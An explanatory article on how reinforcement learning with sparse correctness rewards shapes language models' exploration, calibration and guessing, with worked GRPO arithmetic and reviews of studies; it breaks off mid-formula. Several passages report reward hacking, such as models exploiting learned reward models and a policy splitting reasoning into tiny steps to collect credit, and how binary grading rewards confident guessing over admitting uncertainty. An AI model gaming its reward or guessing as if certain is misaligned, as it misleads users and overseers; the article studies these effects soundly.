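# Exploration, information-seeking and overconfidence in language models trained on sparse correctness rewards

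## How a language model is trained on correctness alone

A language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next. Developers first fit it to a very large body of text, which is called pretraining, and then adjust it to do more useful things than continue documents, which is called post-training. Much of post-training now uses reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, something scores them, and an algorithm changes the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more probable. In mathematics and programming, the scorer can be a simple checker that compares the final number with the known solution, or runs the code against tests, and returns 1 for a correct result and 0 for anything else.

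*Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, for this arrangement. Earlier methods used a reward model, a second neural network that predicts which answers people would prefer. RLVR keeps the same objective but replaces the reward model with a verification function. In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI (2025) trained a model named DeepSeek-R1-Zero with RLVR, without first training it on worked solutions. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

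A reward of 0 or 1 doesn't show how confident the model had reason to be, whether it should have looked something up first, or whether a different approach would also have worked. The effect of these omissions depends on how the training algorithm turns rewards into changes in the model's output probabilities.

### One training step

In reinforcement learning the policy is whatever chooses the actions. Here the policy is the language model, seen as a probability distribution π(y|x) over complete answers y to a prompt x. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, spell out the correspondence: each token is an action, the text so far is the state, and the next state is just the same text with one token added. Nothing else in the world reacts. The problem therefore shrinks to one prompt, one answer and one score. (This stops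 being true once the model may run a search or question a user, because what comes back then depends on someone or something else.)

Each training step begins with a batch of prompts. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the batch held 32 questions, and the model answered each one 16 times, producing 512 answers. Each answer could be up to 32,768 tokens long, a limit that DeepSeek-AI doubled late in training. The 16 answers to a question differ because the model draws each token at random, according to the probabilities it assigns. The checker then marks every answer.

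This is a sparse correctness reward, a single number given after the last token, however long the reasoning. DeepSeek-AI also added a format reward, with equal weight, for putting the reasoning inside prescribed tags, so its model was not trained on correctness alone. For reasoning tasks, the company deliberately avoided learned reward models because it had seen that, in large-scale training, models find ways to score well with them without doing the task well (reward hacking). A checker with a known answer is hard to exploit in this way, which is much of the reason for using such a coarse signal.

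The marks still have to become instructions for change. Most of the experiments on RLVR with open models use group relative policy optimisation, GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, at first with a learned reward model as the scorer. The older algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trains an additional network of about the policy's own size to predict what score to expect. GRPO drops that network and takes the average mark of the other attempts at the same prompt, together with the attempt itself, as the expectation. For answer i in a group of G answers with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage is

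Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

that is, the reward minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation.

Suppose the policy answers a question eight times and two answers are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(2 × 6)/8, about 0.433. Each correct answer gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433, or +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25/0.433, or −0.58. The eight advantages sum to zero, so the two correct answers together carry as much weight as the six wrong ones. These figures use the population standard deviation; dividing by G − 1 inside the square root gives +1.62 and −0.54 instead. *OR Else* (2026) notes that the estimate depends on this convention, the size of the group and the variety of its rewards.

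Every token of an answer receives that answer's advantage. The optimiser then updates the parameters to make tokens with positive advantages more probable in their context and tokens with negative advantages less probable. This process does not identify which step made the answer right or wrong. If a correct answer contains two errors that cancel out, training reinforces both.

GRPO also limits how far one batch can move the policy. It divides a token's new probability by its probability at the time of sampling and clips the ratio. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (Jin, Gao and colleagues, 2025) uses a default clipping threshold of 0.2 in its experiments. With that threshold, once the probability of a token from a correct answer has risen by a fifth, raising it further does not increase the training objective.

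Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that with 0-or-1 rewards, and leaving aside clipping and other regularisers, the update for one prompt equals the standard deviation of the group's rewards multiplied by the difference between two directions in parameter space. This difference is the average direction that makes the correct answers more probable minus the average direction that makes the wrong answers more probable. The standard deviation is 0.433 in the example above. It peaks at 0.5 when half the answers are correct and falls to 0 when they are all correct or all wrong, so a prompt that the policy always fails contributes nothing to the update. Two common variants handle the standard deviation differently. Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by it, which affects confidence as well as the weight that hard questions receive, and DAPO discards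 the groups in which it is zero.

### How widely a policy tries

Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. If the possible next tokens have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is −Σ pⱼ ln pⱼ. Four equally likely tokens give an entropy of 1.39. If one of them has probability 0.97 and the others 0.01 each, the entropy is 0.17, and if one token is certain, it is 0. Researchers usually average entropy over all the tokens of an answer. A fall to a very low average during training is called entropy collapse, and the sampled answers to a prompt are then nearly alike. Jin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on mathematics problems and found that the diversity of its answers rose and fell with its entropy. But a policy can have a fair amount of entropy and very little variety of ideas, for example if it switches between synonyms while always using the same method.

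Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct, is closer to what one usually wants to know. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) gives an unbiased way to estimate it from n sampled answers, where n is at least k. If c of them are correct, the estimate is 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. For the group of eight with two correct answers, pass@4 is 1 − 15/70, or about 0.79. The simpler formula, 1 − (1 − 0.25)⁴, gives 0.68, and the paper shows that it is biased.

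Codex solved 28.8% of 164 programming problems with a single sample, and at least one of 100 samples was correct for 70.2% of them. One problem had a single-sample success rate of 0.005, yet 100 independent samples would contain a correct program about 39% of the time. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while pass@k at large k measures the share of problems the model can solve in many attempts. This is close to what researchers call coverage, which is whether the starting model gives a correct answer enough probability for training to come across it. A policy can improve at k = 1 and get worse at k = 100. When the answer to a problem is a small whole number, some of the success at large k will be luck.

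### How far the policy has moved

Many versions of the training objective contain a second term, which holds the policy near a reference model. The reference model is a copy of the model, usually frozen at the start of training. Clay and colleagues give the standard reasons for it: without such an anchor the policy may exploit flaws in the reward or lose its fluency. The measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL for short, and it comes in two directions. Reverse KL averages over the policy's own answers:

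KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ π(y) ln[π(y)/π_ref(y)]

Forward KL, KL(π_ref‖π), swaps the two distributions and so averages over the answers that the reference model would give.

If the reference model uses each of two solution methods half the time, and training moves the policy to 99% and 1%, reverse KL is 0.64 and forward KL is 1.61. If the policy then drops the second method, reverse KL rises only to 0.69, while forward KL becomes infinite. The asymmetry reverses when the policy adopts a method that the reference model almost never uses, which makes reverse KL large.

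A KL penalty subtracts a multiple of this divergence from the reward, and language-model training nearly always uses the reverse KL. The optimal policy under this penalty can be written exactly as a reweighting of the reference model's own answers. The strength of the penalty varies widely in practice. *DeepSeekMath* used a coefficient of 0.04 and put the penalty directly into the loss to keep the advantage calculation simple. DeepSeek-AI used 0.001 for DeepSeek-R1-Zero and replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained with no KL penalty. Two results reported as using GRPO may therefore come from quite different objectives.

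### How sure the model is, and how one reads it

A model is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence are correct. The usual measure of miscalibration is expected calibration error (ECE), which *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) adopted as its main metric. To compute it, one sorts answers into bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers. If a model gives ten answers at 0.9 confidence and gets six right, and gives ten at 0.5 and gets five right, the gaps are 0.3 and 0, and the ECE is 0.15.

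The Brier score for a single answer is (q − a)², where q is the confidence and a is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. At a confidence of 0.9, a wrong answer scores 0.81 and a right one scores 0.01, while at 0.5 either scores 0.25. Unlike ECE, the Brier score also depends on how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A model that is right half the time and reports 0.5 on every question has an ECE of zero but a Brier score of 0.25, because its confidence is the same whether it is right or wrong.

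A model is overconfident when its confidence exceeds its accuracy. The size of that gap depends on how confidence is measured. One measure uses token probabilities, as when Jin and colleagues compare the average log-probability per token of correct and incorrect answers. Another uses a stated number, as when Damani and colleagues prompt the model to write down its confidence along with its answer. A third uses a forecast, which is the probability the model gives for something still unsettled, such as an event in the world or the success of its own attempt at a task.

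These readings of confidence can differ for uninteresting reasons. Damani and colleagues point out that a model usually commits to an answer during its reasoning, so the tokens of the final answer have high probability regardless of how good the reasoning was. Anyone who claims that training made a model overconfident should therefore say which reading they used.

### Trying another solution, or finding out a missing fact

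In most work on RLVR, exploration means variation among reasoning paths. An algebra problem, for example, contains all the information needed to solve it. The policy can factor, substitute or count cases, and the concern is that training will leave it using only one of these methods. *From Passive to Active Reasoning* (2025) calls such tasks passive reasoning and contrasts them with active reasoning, where the model starts with partial information and must get the rest by asking or retrieving, as in medical diagnosis or planning a trip for a particular person. Information-seeking, which some authors call knowledge-seeking, means acting to learn a needed fact.

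The kind of exploration that helps with algebra does little for a missing fact. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates in three attempts. Eight independent guesses among 365 dates include the right one about 2% of the time. Raising the entropy only spreads the guesses out, whereas one successful search would find the date. But rewarding the final outcome doesn't reliably teach a model to search for information. In *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents*, Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that agents trained this way on active-reasoning tasks can end up failing both to elicit informative feedback and to take in the feedback they do get.

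The word "conservative" is ambiguous here because people use it for three separate habits. A model may abstain too often, declining questions it would have got right. It may take actions that reveal little, such as the vague or repeated questions that *From Passive to Active Reasoning* reports as frequent. Or it may stay close to the reference model. This last usage is the oldest of the three in work on the KL penalty, and Clay and colleagues credit the idea to *Sequence Tutor*, a 2017 paper by Natasha Jaques and others with "conservative fine-tuning" in its subtitle. A policy can easily be conservative in one of these ways and not in another, for example if it stays close to its reference model but guesses whenever it is asked for someone's birthday.

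### The lucky guess and the honest "I don't know"

Damani and colleagues observe that a 0-or-1 reward gives a lucky guess the same score as a well-founded answer, and gives an abstention the same zero as an error. A guess at a birthday has an expected reward of 1/365, while "I don't know" receives 0, so guessing has the higher expected reward whenever the chance of being right is above zero.

GRPO gives an abstention the same advantage as a wrong answer. For example, a model might give eight answers to a question about a date it doesn't know: one lucky guess, six wrong guesses and one "I don't know". The mean reward is 0.125. The lucky guess gets an advantage of +2.65, while the abstention and the wrong guesses each get −0.38. If every guess had been wrong, all eight rewards and advantages would have been zero, and the prompt would not have changed the model. An abstention's advantage is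 therefore never positive.

Over many samples, the reward does separate sound methods from luck. A method that is right nine times in ten collects nine times the reward of one that is right once in ten, so a policy that has both available will drift toward the better one. But the model earns no reward for accurately reporting which method produced the answer, or for noticing that neither will work and that it should search. Kalai and colleagues argue that a search tool doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because binary grading still rewards a guess whenever the search fails to yield a confident answer. They also found that nine of ten widely used benchmarks give no credit for "I don't know", so a developer who tunes a model to do well on these benchmarks faces the same scoring rule again after training.

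A reward doesn't have to give zero for abstaining. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) describes a reward for short factual questions that gives 1 for a correct answer or an explicit admission of uncertainty, and 0 only for a wrong answer. Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, rarely abstained before training with this reward. Afterwards it abstained on 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, a factual test, and on 27.5% of those in GPQA, a set of hard science questions. It mostly abstained where it would otherwise have been wrong, and overall accuracy fell by less than 15% in relative terms. But a model that never answered anything would also earn the full reward, so something other than the reward has to keep the model answering.

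## When a sparse reward gives nothing to learn from

GRPO provides no learning signal when all eight attempts at a prompt earn the same reward, whether that reward is 0 or 1. So if admitting uncertainty earns the full reward, a policy that abstains on every attempt also stops learning. PPO provides almost no signal from a reward of 0 once its value network predicts 0 for the prompt, because the advantage is then about zero.

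It is therefore more useful to define sparsity by how often sampled answers differ in reward than by whether the reward is binary. If the policy answers a prompt correctly with probability p, a group of G independent answers contains both a success and a failure with probability

1 − pᴳ − (1 − p)ᴳ

With eight answers and p = 0.5, the probability that a group contains both right and wrong answers is 0.99, so a 0-or-1 reward isn't sparse on a question of medium difficulty. At a success rate of 3.5%, about 25% of groups contain a success. At 0.5%, about 4% do, and the other 96% produce no update. Larger groups help but require more sampling. At a 0.5% success rate, a group of 64 answers includes a success about 27% of the time, roughly the same as a group of eight at 3.5%. The formula is symmetrical, so a question that the policy gets right 99.5% of the time is as uninformative as one it gets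 right 0.5% of the time. A finer reward scale doesn't help by itself, because a reward with a hundred possible values is still sparse if all eight answers receive the same one.

### One line of film dialogue and one algebra problem

Clay and colleagues tested how much the starting probability matters by changing it. Their simplest task was to produce a 14-word version of the *Forrest Gump* line about life and a box of chocolates. They made two altered copies of each of four open Qwen models using supervised fine-tuning, which normally trains a model to reproduce given text. They trained one copy on a mixture of 20% the target line and 80% other film quotes, which made the line more likely. For the other, they reversed the objective on the target line, which pushed its measured probability to zero. The sparse reward was 0 unless the line appeared, and between 0.5 and 1 if it did, depending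 on how much extra text came with it.

They also used a competition problem from the 2025 AIME. The task is to count the pairs of integers from −100 to 100 that satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. The left side factors into (4x − 3y)(3x + 2y). Setting the first factor to zero gives 51 pairs, and setting the second to zero gives 67. Both counts include (0, 0), so the answer is 117. The sparse reward was 1 for 117 and 0 for anything else.

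Each task also had a dense reward, meaning one that gives partial credit. For the film line, this reward was based on edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn the output into the target. For the algebra problem, it gave credit for intermediate steps. The unmodified models performed as follows.

| Model and task | Success before training | After sparse reward | After dense reward |
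|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, film line | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0% |
| Qwen2-7B, film line | 3.52% | 99.9% | over 98% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, film line | 0.48% | 10.0% | 48.8% |
| Qwen2-1.5B, film line | 0.31% | 0.71% | 7.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, algebra | 3.92% | 10.2% | 92.2% |

Every copy with a raised starting probability learned the film line under the sparse reward. The weakest of these, Qwen2-1.5B, went from 7.96% to 92.5%. The copies with a suppressed probability all stayed at zero. Even the suppressed copy of Qwen3-8B, the largest of the four models, never produced the line in 10,000 samples before or after training.

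Qwen2-7B started near 3.5%, stayed on a plateau for about 40 training steps, and then converged quickly. One would expect this because each success makes the next one more likely, so successes build up slowly at first and faster as they become more common.

Under the sparse reward, Qwen3-1.7B's success rate rose from 0.48% to 10.0% in Clay and colleagues' results table, although they write that it "failed entirely". The final rate is poor, but it is a twentyfold increase. At 10%, about 57% of groups of eight would contain a success (eight is the group size they report for a different set of runs, with random rewards), so training may have ended just as it was beginning to work.

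The algebra result fits the arithmetic less well. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct initially solved the problem slightly more often than Qwen2-7B produced the film line, yet sparse training raised its success rate to only 10.2%. Clay and colleagues attribute this to the model rarely sampling a complete chain of reasoning. But at success rates between 3.9% and 10%, 27% to 57% of groups of eight would include a correct answer. Something other than groups without a correct answer probably held the model back, perhaps the difficulty of working out which steps in a long derivation mattered, or the length of the training run.

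### How far the coverage argument reaches

Clay and colleagues take these results as support for the coverage principle, which they credit to a 2025 paper by Fan Chen and others. It holds that pretraining makes post-training possible mainly by giving good answers a non-negligible probability. For sparse rewards, the argument goes like this:

1. The policy learns only from answers that it samples itself.
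2. Under a 0-or-1 reward, a group of all-wrong answers teaches it nothing.
3. The chance that a group contains a correct answer depends on the probability the policy gives to correct answers, which at the start is the base model's.
4. Nothing raises that probability before the first success.

Sparse training therefore will not teach a behaviour that the base model almost never produces. What counts as "almost never" depends on the number of samples drawn. If none of 10,000 samples succeeds, the true probability of success could still be as high as about 0.03%, at 95% confidence. Clay and colleagues evaluated only 128 samples for the algebra problem, and zero successes in 128 is compatible with a probability of up to 2.3%.

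Clay and colleagues also argue that the limit comes from sparse rewards, not from reinforcement learning itself, because a dense and correct reward can teach behaviours that have "vanishing support in the base model". They contrast this with a 2025 paper by Yang Yue and others, which argues that training mostly makes the base model's existing successes more frequent. The algebra result is weak evidence for their claim. A model that solves a problem 3.9% of the time has a better than 99% chance of solving it at least once in 128 attempts, so the solution was already within reach. The dense rewards also failed wherever the measured starting probability was 0.00%. The experiments do show that partial credit can make a rare success common much faster than a sparse reward can. Clay and colleagues add that the trained model combined partial steps into valid solutions that differed from the one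 in their fine-tuning data. This is more relevant to their claim, but it is a qualitative observation about a single problem.

Their dense reward for that problem was also much better than one could expect for an ordinary training set. They wrote five milestones for it, worth from 0.05 for setting up a correct method to 0.25 for subtracting the duplicated pair, and had a 32-billion-parameter model check each answer against them. The exact answer scored 1 and the near miss, 118, scored 0.6. Later milestones were worth more because, with equal credit, a policy might score well enough by stopping after three steps. Deductions discouraged the policy from repeating early steps for credit and from omitting the final answer box. They trained and tested on the same problem, so the 92.2% is not evidence of skill at any other problem.

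Even this reward could leave the model with nothing to learn from. The copy in which Clay and colleagues had suppressed the correct answer, 117, reached an average reward of about 0.6 without giving that answer once in 128 samples. They interpret this as the model relearning the intermediate steps. But a policy that answered 118 every time would also score exactly 0.6, and a group in which every answer scores 0.6 is as uninformative as one in which every answer scores 0. The film-line reward had a milder version of the same problem. An output that lacks only the last word scores 0.94, so getting the line exactly right adds little reward, and the Qwen3-1.7B copy with the raised probability matched the line less often under the dense reward than under the sparse one.

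### Step rewards that also need a success, and easier problems that don't

Few tasks come with hand-written milestones. A common substitute is to estimate how good a partial answer is by finishing it several times and counting the correct results. A step earns credit if it raises the success rate. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, tested two methods of this kind on a task that their model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, never solved. The model receives a list of the links in a star-shaped graph, with ten branches of ten nodes each, and must write out the path from the centre to a given tip.

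Both methods stayed at zero, as did plain Dr. GRPO and a method designed to encourage varied answers. If no completion ever succeeds, every step gets the same credit, so the dense reward gives the policy no more to learn from than the sparse one. Prakash and Buvanesh then used stronger models, with success rates on the task of about 65% and 85%, to generate the completions. This produced non-zero credit for roughly 50% and 60% of steps, but the policy still didn't learn, and its outputs often degenerated into repeated characters. They suspect that the stronger models were too unlike the policy for credit based on their completions to be useful to it.

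Ordinary Dr. GRPO with a 0-or-1 reward learned the hard task, reaching about 85%, when half of the training set consisted of easier graphs with five branches of five nodes. A model trained on the smaller graphs alone reached about 65% on the large ones. This contradicts the coverage argument's premise that nothing can raise the probability of a correct answer before the first success on that prompt. All prompts share the same parameters, so a skill rewarded on one can make another solvable. Two other mixtures of easy problems didn't help with the hard task. Graphs with two branches of five nodes taught the model to look down two branches and then commit, and graphs with five branches of two nodes taught it a simple lookup.

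This evidence comes from one small model on one synthetic task, which Prakash and Buvanesh chose partly because it requires no outside knowledge. A shared search procedure transfers easily between graphs of different sizes, but it is much less clear that easier history questions would help a model with a fact it has never seen.

### Credit for the correct start of a wrong answer

A process reward model is a network trained to score the individual steps of a solution, so it needs neither handwritten milestones nor a successful completion. *Save the Good Prefix* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses one only to find the first wrong step in a failed answer. According to the process reward model's scores, 88% of 3,000 wrong answers that Qwen3-4B-Base gave during training on mathematics contained at least one correct step before the first error, and on average these correct opening steps made up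 34% of the steps. GRPO treats them the same as the error that follows.

The VPPO method prompts the policy to number its steps. A 7-billion-parameter process reward model scores each step of a wrong answer, and the first step that scores below 0.8 counts as the first error. Every token in a correct answer gets a value of 1. In a wrong answer, tokens before the first error get 0.5 and the rest get 0. To compute advantages, VPPO averages the values within each answer, averages those means across the group, and subtracts the result from each token's value.

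Suppose all eight answers are wrong, each is 100 tokens long, and the first 30 tokens of each earn a credit of 0.5. The average credit per token is then 0.15, both within each answer and across the group, so the opening tokens get an advantage of +0.35 and the rest get −0.15. GRPO would give no learning signal here because all eight answers get the same reward. VPPO's signal comes entirely from differences within each answer. It makes the openings more likely and the continuations less likely, which leaves the policy to try other continuations from the same point.

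Liu and colleagues analyze a simplified model of reasoning as a tree with H layers and few correct paths. They prove that, up to logarithmic factors, the number of samples needed grows at least as fast as 2ᴴ/H with the sparse reward and no faster than H with their reward. The measured gains are far smaller. Averaged over eight mathematics benchmarks, accuracy rose from 33.7% with GRPO to 35.4% with VPPO for Qwen3-4B-Base, from 36.6% to 38.0% for Qwen3-8B-Base, and from 42.9% to 44.8% for the instruction-tuned Qwen3-4B. On the AIME problems from 2024 and 2025, pass@128 rose by between 2.5 and 6.6 points. The gains may be modest partly because ordinary training sets contain many questions the model can already solve sometimes, and GRPO can learn from these.

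They also tested whether the correct openings were worth keeping. For 8 of 30 AIME questions, all 32 full attempts failed, but continuing from the correct opening of a failed attempt produced at least one right answer. However, they sampled 32 continuations from every opening, up to 1,024 per question, so some of these successes may be due to the extra attempts.

The quality of the step scores limits the method. On 1,700 wrong solutions with known first errors, the process reward model found the exact step 63.2% of the time. It placed the error too early in 25.0% of cases, which only withholds some credit, and too late in 7.3%, which rewards a mistake. When the whole correct opening earned credit, the policy also learned to exploit the scheme by splitting its reasoning into many tiny steps, so that more text came before the first flagged error. Liu and colleagues countered this by withholding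 credit from the last part of the opening. A simpler method, which mixed the average step score into the final reward, did worse than plain GRPO on all three models.

### When a denser reward does worse

In a game or a shopping task, the model takes many actions before it receives a final reward, so partial rewards should matter more. In *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-Turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Wang and Ammanabrolu (2025) varied how often the model received partial rewards in TextWorld, a text adventure in which the player types commands to move between rooms and handle objects. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 3,000 games with either PPO or RLOO, an algorithm that compares each attempt with the average of the others. Before training, the model won 29% of its games.

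| Average steps per reward | PPO | RLOO |
|---|---|---|
| 10.22 (sparse) | 0.41 | 0.35 |
| 2.89 | 0.29 | 0.55 |
| 1.17 | 0.58 | 0.55 |

With PPO, the intermediate density eliminated the gain from the sparse reward, but the highest density produced the best result of all. RLOO improved at the first increase in density and stayed at that level. Wang and Ammanabrolu conclude that reward density needs to be tuned to the algorithm, and warn that badly designed intermediate rewards can misguide the agent.

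The dip may not be real. The results come from 100 held-out games and have no error bars. If the two test results are independent, the difference between 0.41 and 0.29 is about 1.8 standard errors, before allowing for variation between training runs. Still, older forms of reinforcement learning have shown similar drops. *Zero-Incentive Dynamics* (2025) reports that increasing reward density can lower the success rate, and that a policy gets worse as the delay between completing a subtask and receiving its reward grows.

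What the partial reward measures also makes a difference. On SWE-Gym, a set of real software repairs, Wang and Ammanabrolu trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO. A reward for passing the full test suite left its score at 4.2%, against 4% before training. A reward equal to the share of tests passed brought it to 22%. When other models wrote the tests, the scores were 7.2% and 9.3%. (They evaluate SWE-Gym by the share of tests passed, which is the very thing that the successful reward pays for, so the contrast is probably somewhat flattering.)

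In *RSPO*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on WebShop, a simulated shopping site. The only reward was a set of partial, step-by-step scores from a second model, which had learned to divide the final outcome among the steps. Qwen's success rate rose and then fell, while the average score kept climbing.

Their remedy uses the dense reward only to find things to try. They train a copy of the policy on that reward for three steps and let the copy attempt the task. They then replace its dense scores with the true outcomes and mix its most successful attempts into the main policy's training, where they make up one-eighth of each batch. The main policy therefore learns partly from attempts it would not have made itself, which the coverage argument rules out. Success on WebShop rose from 65.1% to 70.6%, but the size of the gain is uncertain because each method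 had only three training runs, with standard deviations of 5.9 and 4.3 points.

### Rewards that differ for no reason

A random reward is the extreme case of a dense but uninformative one. Rewards differ within nearly every group, but the differences have nothing to do with the answers. Even so, *Spurious Rewards* (Rulin Shao and others, 2025) reported that training with random rewards could improve the mathematics scores of Qwen models. Clay and colleagues suspected that the prompts were responsible. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, on either 100 mathematics prompts or 10,000 varied conversations. Training on the mathematics prompts reproduced the gains. Training on the conversations improved the score on one mathematics benchmark minimally and lowered it on another, and entropy jumped at the first step and stayed high.

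OLMo 3, an open model family without Qwen's strong bias towards mathematics, gained nothing from either kind of prompt. After about 400 training steps on 10,000 mixed prompts, the entropy of its supervised fine-tuned version rose sharply and its scores collapsed in mathematics, general knowledge and instruction following. With 100 mathematics prompts, entropy fell slightly and scores fell mainly in mathematics. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, dropped from 86% to about 32%, while general knowledge fell only from about 65% to 62%.

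Clay and colleagues explain the narrow case by frequency. The policy samples its most probable answers most often, so random rewards fall on them most often, and repetition over a small set of prompts entrenches them. Whether this helps or hurts depends on whether those answers are correct. The explanation is incomplete for an algorithm such as GRPO, because random penalties also fall on those answers most often. Random advantages average to zero for every answer, so the expected update before clipping is zero, and any steady drift must have another source. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) attributes the drift to the clipping of probability ratios, which it finds biases training under spurious rewards towards lower entropy. It also finds that lowering entropy is not enough to improve performance. Clipping could account for the narrow runs, but it doesn't obviously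 explain why entropy rose on the broad prompts.

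## Why rewarded answers crowd out other correct ones

Even an accurate, frequent reward can narrow what a policy tries. Suppose the prompt asks for a prime number between 20 and 30, so the correct answers are 23 and 29. The policy answers 23 (call it A) 40% of the time, 29 (B) 10% of the time, and 27, which is wrong, the other 50%. The checker gives 1 for either prime. Training doesn't keep A and B in their original ratio, which would put them at 80% and 20% once the error was gone.

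A language model computes a score, or logit, for each possible output. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. If each answer has its own logit zᵢ, the expected policy-gradient update is

Δzᵢ = η pᵢ (rᵢ − r̄)

where η is the step size, pᵢ the answer's probability, rᵢ its reward and r̄ the policy's average reward. The term in brackets is the advantage. Here the average reward is 0.5, so A and B both have an advantage of +0.5, and the wrong answer has −0.5. With a step size of 1, A's logit rises by 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 and B's by 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. The pushes are equally strong, but the policy samples A four times as often, so A gets four times as many.

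After that step, the probabilities are 49.7% for A, 10.7% for B and 39.6% for the error. B has gained slightly, but A is now 4.6 times as likely as B, up from 4 times. If training continues in small steps until accuracy reaches 96.4%, A has 90.7% and B has 5.7%. At the original ratio, B would have had 19.3%. GRPO's division by the standard deviation changes only how fast the policy moves along this path.

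B's own probability can also fall. If the wrong half is split among five answers at 10% each, the first step raises A to 45.7% and lowers B to 9.8%, even though B is correct and earned the full reward.

Sampling makes the imbalance less predictable. A group of eight answers contains no B about 43% of the time, and then B's logit doesn't move while A's usually rises. If two correct answers started out equally likely, chance would soon make one more likely than the other, and its lead would then tend to grow. In a real model the answers share parameters, so training on A can also raise or lower B's probability, an effect this arithmetic leaves out.

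### When entropy falls

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, derive a general rule for what such updates do to entropy. For a given state s (the text so far), the change in entropy over one step is approximately

ΔH ≈ −η Cov[ln π(a|s), π(a|s)·A(s,a)]

where the covariance is over actions a drawn from the policy π, and A(s,a) is the advantage. The covariance is positive when the outputs that were already likely are the ones whose logits rise most. Entropy then falls. If a rare output has a high advantage, it pulls the covariance down and can make entropy rise.

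The derivation assumes that each state-action pair has its own logit, that the step is small enough for a first-order approximation, and that training uses the plain policy gradient on samples from the current policy. It also leaves out how an update changes which states the policy visits.

The prime example shows that a policy can be losing a correct answer while its entropy rises. With a single wrong answer at 50%, training pushes down the most likely output. The covariance is −0.036, and the first step raises entropy from 0.943 to 0.953. With five wrong answers at 10% each, the covariance is +0.078 and entropy falls from 1.75 to 1.66. A gains on B by exactly the same factor in both cases.

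Cui and colleagues checked the rule by training Qwen2.5-7B using GRPO without clipping, treating each complete answer as one action. The covariance stayed positive throughout and closely followed the rate at which entropy fell. It was higher on easy prompts, where the likely answers are mostly right. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (Yu, Li and Wu, 2026) tested the approximation between saved checkpoints of Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, and it gave the right direction of change in 42 of 44 cases. The test used the observed logit changes, so it supports the approximation but doesn't show that the advantages caused those changes.

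Cui and colleagues also propose an empirical law that connects entropy H to validation accuracy R:

R = −a·exp(H) + b

They trained 11 base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics and programming, without a KL penalty or an entropy bonus, and fitted the constants a and b separately for each model. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 of 2,400 gradient steps. For the Qwen2.5 models, a curve fitted to the first 36 training steps predicted accuracy over the next 200 with an average error of about one percentage point. Under this law, a policy's accuracy rises as its entropy falls, up to a ceiling of b − a when entropy reaches zero.

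But two quantities that both change quickly and then level off will usually fit a smooth curve, whether or not one limits the other. Cui and colleagues say the relationship may not be universal, because work with other models or with off-policy data has found different patterns.

### Dividing the reward by an answer's probability

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the usual explanation for lost variety, too little exploration, is incomplete. They study an idealised policy that picks one outcome and receives its reward, with no sampling noise and no difficulty in finding the good outcomes. For any two outcomes i and j, the log of their probability ratio changes at the rate

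pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ

where a is the advantage. With equal rewards, the more likely outcome has the larger product, which increases its probability and then its product. They conclude that maximising expected return makes collapse inevitable whatever the exploration strategy, entropy bonus or optimiser.

The preference for A comes from taking ordinary gradient steps on softmax logits, not from the goal of maximizing expected reward. A policy that splits its answers 50/50 between the two primes gets exactly the same expected reward as one that always says 23. Cui and colleagues also analyse the natural policy gradient, which changes logits in proportion to the advantage alone. The logits of A and B would then rise equally, and their probabilities would keep their 4:1 ratio. Adding an entropy bonus to the expected reward also changes the outcome. If the bonus is α times the entropy, the best policy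 gives each answer a probability proportional to exp(r/α), where r is the answer's reward, so A and B become equally likely.

Still, GRPO takes ordinary gradient steps, so the feedback loop can affect it. Sinha and colleagues show this on a small grid with two equally rewarded destinations, one reachable by 35 paths and the other by 7. GRPO found both early in training, then settled on the one with 35 paths almost 100% of the time, despite an entropy bonus.

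Their remedy, inverse-probability scaling, divides each outcome's reward by its current probability and treats that probability as a constant when computing the gradient. The logit update becomes

Δzᵢ = η (rᵢ − pᵢ Σr)

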